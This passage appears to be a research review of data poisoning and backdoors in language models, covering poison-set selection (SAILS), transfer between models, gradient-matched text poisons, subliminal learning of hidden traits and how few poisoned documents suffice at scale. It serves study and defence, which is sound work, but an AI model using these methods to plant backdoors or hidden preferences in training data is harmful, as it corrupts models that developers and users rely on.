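where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best of all the sets rated. The scorer can underestimate the best set by at most $\eta$ and overestimate the sets that displace it by at most $\eta$.

Most random sets never succeed, but their losses still show which ones came close, so the scorer predicts loss instead of attack success.

The table compares methods at small scale. Apart from the random average, each row gives the best set found with 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The influence scores combine TRAK with the similarity between the model's internal features for the candidate and for the test prompts.

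| How the poisons were chosen | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| At random, best set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Influence scores, best set | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

With equal budgets, influence scores did no better on average than random search. The SAILS row slightly overstates that method's performance because it reports the strongest version for each behaviour, but SAILS's lead is too large for this selection to explain fully.

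The choice of examples also matters on other models. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, through a commercial interface that hides the model's internals. With two poisoned examples and 200 fine-tuning runs, SAILS reached 72% on the refusal task, compared with 46% for the best random pair. However, the scorer SAILS used here was trained on Kimi-K2.5's own results, so the experiment doesn't test whether poisons transfer between models.

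### From small fine-tuning runs to larger ones

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether a scorer could transfer to a different training set-up. They trained it on about 1,500 small runs and used it to choose poisons for full-scale runs, which had 900 to 1,000 clean examples instead of 100 or 200, 5–9 poisoned examples instead of 2–5, and 100 passes through the data instead of 50. The victim model was still LLaMA-3-8B, so "full-scale" refers to the amount of fine-tuning, not the size of the model.

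| How the poisons were chosen | Full-scale runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average | 10 | 20% | 29% | 34% |
| At random, best set | 10 | 29% | 35% | 37% |
| At random, best set | 120 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| Influence scores, best set | 10 | 48% | 43% | 56% |
| SAILS scorer from small runs | 10 | 80% | 69% | 58% |

The fairest comparison is with the best of 120 random sets, which takes about as much computation as SAILS once the small runs are included. The scorer beat this baseline by an average of 17 percentage points, but for compliance it barely outperformed influence scores.

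The scorer was trained only on sets smaller than the ones it had to rank. In a separate test, scorers trained only on single examples ranked larger sets poorly, while those trained on sets one example smaller than the target size did nearly as well as those trained on the target size. This suggests that the scorer learns how examples combine, and that these combinations still matter in larger sets.

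Changing the victim's batch size had a less predictable effect. The main experiments use full-batch training, in which the model sees every example before each weight update. This makes results reproducible, but developers usually update after each small batch. With batches of 32, the sets chosen by SAILS still did better on average than those chosen by influence scores, but results varied considerably between seeds.

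Doubling the clean data reduced attack success to 0% for every set under full-batch training, but with batches of 32, attack success still reached 71% on some seeds. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the noise of small batches, but the number of updates may also be a reason. With about 400 examples, batches of 32 give 13 updates per pass instead of one. The step size and number of passes were the same, so the model had many more chances to learn the backdoor.

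### The same sets on nine other models

To test transfer between models, Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets that SAILS had selected on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets. Without changing the sets, they fine-tuned nine other models on each one. Five were LLaMA models, and the rest came from Google (Gemma), Mistral, Alibaba (Qwen) and 01.AI (Yi).

The reported transfer is broad for refusal and compliance and mixed for the command. The table gives the triggered loss on each victim for the best selected set, then for the best random set. A lower loss means a stronger attack.

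| Victim | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.26, 0.42 | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.38, 0.40 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2.01, 1.99 | 1.94, 1.78 | 1.41, 1.38 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.27, 1.27 | 0.38, 0.40 | 1.06, 1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.37, 1.34 | 2.95, 2.87 | 0.95, 1.07 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.66, 0.69 | 1.43, 2.19 | 0.79, 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59, 0.59 | 1.31, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.44, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.70 |
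| Qwen3-4B | 1.50, 1.53 | 1.35, 1.53 | 0.58, 0.69 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.05, 1.01 | 1.70, 1.65 | 0.71, 0.64 |

The best selected set beat the best random set on six of nine victim models for refusal, four for the command and six for compliance. This is weak evidence that the selection transferred, because if the two kinds of set were equally good, six or more wins out of nine would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Many of the gaps are also tiny. For refusal, only LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the surrogate, has a gap larger than 0.04.

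The comparison also picks the best of ten sets separately for each victim, which an attacker who doesn't know the victim can't do. Muhamed and colleagues therefore averaged each set's loss over all nine victims, relative to the average random set. By this measure, the best selected set had the lowest loss for all three behaviours, and for refusal and compliance many other selected sets also beat the random average. For the command, the best selected set scored 0.927 and the best random set 0.936, which is practically a tie.

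A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor works. On LLaMA-3-8B, random refusal sets had an average loss of 0.86 and succeeded 4% of the time. On five of the nine other models, even the best selected set had a loss above 0.86. If loss and success are related in a similar way in those models, the refusal backdoor hardly ever worked on them. The random sets did no better there, so a poor match with the surrogate can't be the main cause. Those models may have needed more poisoned examples or a different learning rate.

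Muhamed and colleagues suggest that selected sets transfer partly because of their content. The strongest sets mostly combined short, open-ended requests on unrelated subjects, a pattern that is not specific to LLaMA. But the content that works depends on the behaviour. The ten requests most typical of strong refusal sets did not overlap with those for the command, though both came from the same pool.

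Belonging to the same model family didn't reliably help either. For the command, Muhamed and colleagues found that selected sets beat random ones on average on the other LLaMA models but not on the rest. In their table, that advantage comes almost entirely from LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the selected sets did slightly worse than random ones on average over the other four. The strength of the random sets was also more closely correlated between Mistral and Qwen than between some pairs of LLaMA models, though these correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten sets.

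### Influence scores computed on the victim

Muhamed and colleagues computed TRAK influence scores separately on ten models, used each model's scores to choose a poison set, and tested every set on all ten models. No victim's own set was the strongest of the ten for any of the three behaviours, even though influence scores should work best when the attacker has the victim's own gradients, because the surrogate and the victim are then the same model.

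They conclude that influence is specific to each model, so selections based on it don't transfer. This explanation doesn't fit the result well, because if TRAK had captured something specific to a model, its set should have worked especially well on that model. The scores were more likely poor guides to a set's strength on any model, as their weak correlations with measured effects suggest.

The comparison also puts one set from the victim against nine from other models. If all ten were equally good, the victim's own set would win about 3 of the 30 cases. The probability that it would win none would be 4% if the cases were independent, but they are not, since one unusually strong set could win on many victims. The experiment therefore shows no visible advantage from having the victim's gradients with this method, but it does not show that another model's gradients are generally better.

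### Gradient matching on text

The poisons in *Pick Your Poison* contain the unwanted answer, so a filter could search for it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts gradient matching from images to text, so that a model learns an answer that never appears in its training data. The method is meant to help dataset owners detect whether someone has trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and later checks whether a suspect model has learned to connect them.

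As with images, the owner looks for poisoned texts whose training gradient on the surrogate points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from training on the secret. Tokens can't change gradually, so Bouaziz and colleagues replace each one with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjust these probabilities by gradient descent, and then sample actual tokens from them.

Researchers tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. They made the poison on a cleanly trained model, then trained a new one from scratch with different starting weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. This is a much harder test than fine-tuning, because the poison has to survive a full pretraining run. The new models learned secrets at all three sizes, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

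Bouaziz and colleagues use a less demanding measure of success than most backdoor tests. They count a hit if a secret token is among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions, even if the model wouldn't produce it. A model that never saw the poison has an $\ell/V$ chance of a hit, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, here 49,136. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of getting at least as many hits by chance.

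Bouaziz and colleagues tested transfer using every pairing of three model sizes (135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters) as surrogate and victim, with four secrets that each had a one-token response. When the victim was the smallest model and the test used the top ten predictions, the p-values were $8\times10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size, $2\times10^{-7}$ with the 360-million surrogate and $3\times10^{-11}$ with the 1.4-billion one. They conclude that poisons transfer well between sizes and that larger surrogates make better poisons for small models.

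The p-values make the differences look larger than they are. The probability of at least $h$ hits out of four is approximately

$$\binom{4}{h}\left(\frac{10}{49{,}136}\right)^{h},$$

which gives the three reported values for one, two and three hits. The surrogates therefore differed by a single secret at each step. Even one hit is unlikely by chance, so there is good evidence that some transfer occurred, but four secrets are too few to rank the surrogates. The surrogates also differed in how long they had trained. The smallest had seen 100 billion tokens and the others 20 billion, while the small victim saw only 5 billion. A surrogate of the victim's size may have done worst because it was much further along in training.

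All three models also share one design and one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The method assumes that the dataset's owner knows both. Bouaziz and colleagues made their poisons on models trained with similar hyperparameters to the victim's. They did not test other tokenizers, which would split the poisoned text into different tokens, so the victim would never train on the exact sequence that the owner optimised.

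The poisons were also easy to remove, since they read as strings of unrelated words and a standard quality classifier labelled every one as low quality. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better than gradient matching, although a developer could then stop the model from repeating its training text.

Poisons made on a smaller model can also affect larger ones during fine-tuning. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that poisons optimised on Llama-2-7B made the 13B and 70B versions less safe.

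### Content-based poisons on twelve models

*PoisonForge* gives the broadest evidence on poisons not optimised for a particular victim model. It used another language model to write poisoned responses that mention a chosen year, animal, place or person, and kept the versions that read most naturally. It then added ten of these to 1,000 clean examples and fine-tuned twelve models on the mixture. The models came from five families and had 2 to 32 billion weights.

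On a poem-writing task, the average success rate across 16 versions of the poison ranged from 26% for Mistral-7B to 52% for Qwen-2-14B. The most effective version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on eleven of the twelve models and 57% of the time on Mistral-7B. For every model, the chosen content appeared on average in fewer than 1.5% of responses to unrelated tasks.

The design of the poison usually mattered more than the choice of model. Mentioning the chosen content five times in each poisoned response, instead of once, roughly doubled success for every model and type of content. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict whether success would be low, medium or high from the poison's design and the model's size. It was right 71% of the time for models left out of its training data. For left-out tasks, accuracy fell to 48% and 38%, but adding the length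 of the task's input as a feature raised it to 75% and 83%. An attacker could therefore predict how well a poison will work on a new model more easily than on a new task.

These poisons transfer so well partly because they draw on a concept that every model already has from pretraining. In one version, the ten poisoned responses contained seven different years, but the fine-tuned models used 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. The models had learned to insert a year, not just to repeat the ones they had seen. When the target was male pop singers instead, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the poison, and average success was 13%, compared with 78% for years.

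### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of these fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that needs less memory than training all the weights. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 3% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The change $BA$ can affect the model in at most 64 independent directions.

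PoisonForge compared the two methods on three models, using the same poisons. It applied LoRA either to the attention layers alone or to both the attention and MLP layers. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, attention only | LoRA, attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 41% | 44% |
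| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2% | 40% | 45% |

Full fine-tuning may dilute the poison by spreading its effect over all the weights, while LoRA may concentrate it in a few directions. However, the comparison also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA ($10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-5}$), with six passes through the data for both methods. Developers often use a higher rate for LoRA, so the comparison may reflect common practice, but it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

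The benchmark scores give some reason to suspect the step size. On average, scores differed from the original models' by 0.4 percentage points after full fine-tuning and by 0.8 after LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models may have changed less overall, and so learned less from the poison. Testing both methods at several learning rates would help settle this.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always protect a model from poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B shopping agent on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. With the best pair that SAILS selected, the agent chose the attacker's product in 91% of tests. With the median random pair, it never did, so the choice of examples mattered here too.

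The comparison may also depend on how the developer sets up LoRA, but PoisonForge used a single rank. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning under backdoors and untargeted poisoning, and varies the rank and the spread of LoRA's starting weights.

Whether the loss included the instructions also had a large effect, even with LoRA. By default, PoisonForge calculated the loss only on the model's responses, which contain the poisoned content. Including the instructions as well reduced average success on the same three models from 39% to 18%. Success fell by only 7 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but from 37% to 4% for Qwen-2-7B. The average drop of 21 points is nearly as large as the 26-point gap between the most and least vulnerable of the twelve models.

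## Why do some hidden signals pass only between related language models?

A language model, called the student, can acquire a preference by training on text written by another model, the teacher, even if a reader would find no trace of that preference in the text. Whether it does depends on the kind of text and how closely the two models are related. Lists of numbers have a strong effect when both models started from the same weights and usually a weak one otherwise, while ordinary prose can affect models from other developers. The teacher corresponds to the surrogate in the earlier experiments, and the student to the victim.

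### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls through its system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to this trait, then fine-tuned a student, the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

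The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes the original finding that data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect near zero when Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o.

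### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher learns the trait in one small gradient step, $\Delta_T=-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. On some unrelated input, this step changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of $\eta$, it moves by

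$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so if the steps are small, the student never moves away from the trait, whatever the input is about. This argument requires both models to have the same $J$, which they do because their weights are the same. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for one training step.

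For example, a model with two weights and one output might have $J=(1,2)$ and $\Delta_T=(3,1)$, so the teacher's output rises by 5. A student with the same starting weights moves along $5\times(1,2)=(5,10)$, whose inner product with the teacher's step is 25. A different student might have $J=(2,-1)$ and need to move along $(1,3)$ to acquire the trait. The same rise in output moves this student along $(10,-5)$, whose inner product with $(1,3)$ is $-5$, so it moves slightly away from the trait. With other numbers, it could have moved towards the trait.

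The theorem gives the sign of the effect but not its size, and it covers only one step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a full training run. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on images of random noise, only to match three extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student averaged 55% accuracy on real digits over 100 seeds. The cosine between its training gradient and the gradient for recognising digits averaged only 0.0075, but was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, which is chance. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists.

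A student doesn't always pick up its teacher's hidden signal, even when both start from the same weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a network to recognize digits and clothing, then made a poisoned teacher from it by swapping the labels of trousers and sandals. The student started from the same clean network and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A narrow fully connected student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher did, but two convolutional networks picked up essentially none of the confusion. In the convolutional networks, the weights the poison changed apparently had little effect on the digit outputs. In a separate test with noise images, the student also learned less once the teacher's weights had moved far from the shared starting point.

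### A direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (its internal values while it processes text) to push its behaviour in some direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

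where $h$ is the model's activation on prompt $x$ with either the trait-inducing or a neutral system prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in the finished student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

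The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding each animal's vector to Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.75 with the preference that students acquired in training. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect, including frogs and rabbits, didn't transfer.

On this account, adding the owl vector makes the model favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. The second effect depends on the model. A student with the same weights can reproduce the numbers by learning the owl vector, but in another model the same numbers may not correspond to an owl vector. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a model's own steering vector helped it predict text from a teacher with the same trait. The vectors reliably helped on text from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This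 evidence is indirect because the test didn't train a student on the other model's text.

A single vector doesn't account for everything that can transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student that reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters after training on unrelated data, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. Blank and colleagues also reported that subliminal learning needs LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but later experiments obtained it with full fine-tuning and plain SGD. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that, even without a change of model, the transferred preference often weakened or vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training.

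### Weak transfer between unrelated models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports those later experiments, which used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose members differ in known ways, such as their starting weights or pretraining data. Student models were trained on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. Control students were trained on numbers from the same teacher models without the preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

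| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
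| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so a shared initialisation isn't necessary. But transfer was usually much weaker between different models, and the medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls. Starting weights mattered in Pythia, but in OLMo a shared pretraining dataset helped slightly more. The strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

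Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on students trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while a Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. A test with a few dozen questions could easily miss an effect as small as Llama's, which may be one reason earlier studies found none.

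Identical weights don't guarantee strong transfer either. When Tang and colleagues took both teacher and student from the same early point in Pythia's pretraining, the teacher could already express its preference almost perfectly, but little of it passed to the student. Transfer rose sharply only later in pretraining. The theorem allows this because it sets no minimum size for the effect, but something models learn during pretraining must make the effect large. Models also developed the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to pick one up, and swapping teacher and student could change the result considerably, as swapping surrogate and victim did in the *MetaPoison* experiments.

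Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only these frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggested that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and vice versa. The Pythia result fits that idea, though Blank and colleagues cite a study in which the preference still transferred when training excluded such linked numbers.

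### Log-linearity

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation that also covers ordinary text. Let $\Pr_M[r\mid s,p]$ be the probability that model $M$ gives response $r$ to prompt $p$ under system prompt $s$. Their hypothesis, called log-linearity, is that

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle.$$

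Here $\psi$ turns a prompt and response into a vector, $\phi$ does the same for a system prompt, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. About 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure in real models. Subtracting the value with no system prompt gives each training example a score for how well it fits a behaviour:

$$\Delta_{p,r}=\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r\mid s,p]-\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r\mid p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\rangle.$$

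If $s$ is "you love owls", an answer about owls has a high score, but almost any text has a small positive or negative one. Training on many examples with slightly positive scores can have a strong combined effect. Suppose each example is a vector of length 1 that is random except for a component of 0.01 in the owl direction, so its cosine with that direction is 0.01. The sum of 10,000 examples has a component of 100 in the owl direction and a random remainder about 100 long, so its cosine is about 0.7.

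This accounts for the original experiment, because responses from an owl-loving teacher have positive scores on average. It also suggests that selecting the right subset of existing data can produce the same effect. Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and scored each pair by the difference $\Delta_{p,r^+}-\Delta_{p,r^-}$. Depending on the target behaviour, students trained on the highest-scoring pairs began to mention a certain animal, answer in a language absent from the data, or adopt a harmful persona.

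Transfer to other models requires a further assumption, that different models represent the same prompt and response in similar ways. Syla and Li (2026) call this the approximate universality of $\psi$ in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. If it holds, examples that push one model towards a behaviour should push others towards it too. The paper *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* used OLMo-2-7B to select data, trained other models on it, and reports that the effects persisted across architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same selection method and also found that its effects transfer to different student models.

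The mathematical guarantee covers fewer cases than these experiments. As Shetty (2026) presents it in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, the theorem assumes that the model selecting the data is close to the student's starting model. Even if each model is log-linear, the two may not share $\psi$. If they shared it for all text, number sequences should also transfer well, but they don't. The hypothesis therefore holds only if $\psi$ is more similar across models for prose than for numbers. Researchers could test this by having two models score the same examples and checking whether the correlation between their scores predicts transfer.

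### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues found much stronger transfer between model families when the teacher wrote ordinary answers in prose. The hidden trait was a favourable view of a person, country or religion. They measured success mainly by asking each student for its favourite in 50 differently worded questions and counting how often it named the target. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of two teachers, four students and four targets. The next table gives the results for three additional students trained on text from Gemma-3-12B. Students trained on clean text never named either target.

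| Student | A former US president | A religion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Qwen3-14B was the most affected student for the president and the least affected for the religion, so none of the three was consistently the easiest to influence. Belonging to the teacher's family didn't consistently make a student more affected either. Gemma-4-12B, the only other Google model, was the least affected for the president and about as affected as Llama for the religion.

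In a broader test with 30 public figures, more of the targets gained in Gemma-3-27B than in the 12B and 4B versions. The result also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. On a Gemma-3 student, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The main experiments used only poisoned examples, so their success rates don't apply to an attacker who controls a small part of a dataset.

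### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Signals specific to a model's weights best explain why numbers work so much better when teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes this view furthest, arguing that a shared initialisation is required because the link between a preference and the numbers depends on essentially random structure in the network. Tang and colleagues' results rule out such a strict requirement. Weight-specific signals also can't explain why a Llama or Qwen model learned so readily from Gemma's prose.

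Draganov and colleagues suggest that all the models learn common associations between subtle patterns of wording and the target during pretraining. Large models are all trained on much the same human writing, so many of these associations should be similar, whereas nothing in that writing ties owls to particular numbers. This would also explain why the effect tended to be larger for figures that a student model already favored, although that trend was weak and became noisy in the largest model. This explanation is the same idea as a shared $\psi$, but nobody has yet identified the patterns responsible.

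The poison may also contain faint overt content that filters miss. In a discussion of the online post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the researchers say that a Claude model, told only that a dataset might be poisoned, identified the target in one of three cases, so at least that dataset held a recognisable clue. Tang and colleagues found a related problem when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. These included probabilities for animal names, even though the text never mentioned the animal. The preference passed between many different models this way, but once they removed animal names from the calculation, almost none of it passed from the smallest Pythia to a larger one.

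Overt content probably doesn't fully explain how Phantom Transfer passes between models. Draganov and colleagues also produced text by adding a steering vector to Gemma-3-4B instead of giving it a prompt. They left this text unfiltered, and some of it openly expressed the target sentiment, yet the success rate on two other models stayed below 20% in most settings. They call this result confusing. One possible explanation is that a steering vector mostly leaves traces specific to one model, as Blank and colleagues' account implies, while a prompt changes wording in ways that also affect other models. The smaller teacher may also have produced less effective text.

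The associations are hard to separate from the overt content, because a phrase that every model links to a politician may also remind an attentive reader of that politician. Both resemble content-based poisons, while the number sequences behave more like poisons optimised on one surrogate model. A developer who trains on another model's outputs can therefore expect a different base model to weaken signals in numbers, but can't count on this when the data are prose.

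## Are larger language models easier or harder to poison?

Larger language models usually learn a poison at least as readily as smaller ones, even when it makes up a much smaller share of their training data. It is less clear whether the poison survives the developer's later training. In one set of experiments, survival rose steeply with model size, and in another it fell.

Part of the disagreement comes from what "larger" means. Larger models usually train on more data, so a comparison between sizes can hold constant either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, but not both.

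### The same fine-tuning data for every size

Fine-tuning avoids this problem, because models of every size can train on the same few thousand examples. Early results were mixed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. A poison that taught the models to classify negative texts as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. A poison meant to worsen the models' answers on other tasks affected the largest model least.

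Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. The poisons taught compliance with harmful requests, a political bias, or a backdoor that put security flaws into code. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning. They then fitted

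$$\text{rise}=\alpha_s+\gamma_r+\beta\log M,$$

where $M$ is the number of weights, $\alpha_s$ is a constant for each model series and $\gamma_r$ is a constant for each poison rate. After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more. The backdoor result was not statistically significant.

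Larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 were less affected than smaller ones, the reverse of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) could be the reason, or that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually easy to poison. With Gemma-2 excluded, the trend was statistically significant for all three poisons from the second training pass onwards.

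The harmfulness scores may exaggerate the effect of size. A harmful answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing, so a more capable model can score higher without being more willing to comply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* points out this problem and uses behaviours that are easier to measure. Bowen and colleagues think larger models may learn more from each example, or may lose their safety training more easily, but their experiments don't separate these explanations.

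### Poison count and poison rate

A common rule for pretraining, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per weight. If an attacker places $N$ documents of $k$ tokens each in a training set of $D$ tokens, the poison rate is

$$r=\frac{Nk}{D}=\frac{Nk}{20M}.$$

If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the poisoning rate is inversely proportional to model size, so an attacker needs more documents to keep the rate constant in a larger model.

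*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested which of the two matters. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is high for gibberish. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

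With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The next table shows what share of the training data 250 documents make up under the 20-token rule, and how many documents the attacker would need to match the smallest model's poison rate.

| Model size | Training tokens | Rate with 250 documents | Documents for a 0.0035% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
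| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, although its poison rate was about 22 times lower. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

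The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents could still rise or fall with model size by a factor of up to 2.5, because these tests show only that the smallest number that works is between 100 and 250 at each size.

The main comparison also increases clean data along with model size. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, which could offset dilution by the extra clean data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. This fourfold change made little difference, so more data diluted the poison only weakly even when model size stayed the same.

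Their fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted the attack success rate $S$ with

$$S\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{N}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $N$ is the number poisoned. According to this equation, a dataset 100 times as large needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other equations could fit their results equally well.

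The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 examples, about 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success at the highest learning rate, but a rate 16 times lower required about 90. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so differences in learning rate can hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one.

### Why extra clean data may dilute a backdoor so little

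A rough calculation suggests why the count can matter more than the rate. Suppose training makes one pass through $n$ examples in batches of $B$, with learning rate $\eta$. Each poisoned example enters one update, where averaging over the batch divides its gradient by $B$. If the poisoned examples have similar gradients $g$, their total push on the weights is about

$$\frac{\eta N g}{B},$$

which does not depend on $n$. More clean data puts more updates between the poisoned examples but doesn't weaken the push from each one. Clean examples also rarely contain the trigger, so they may do little to reverse what the model has learned about it.

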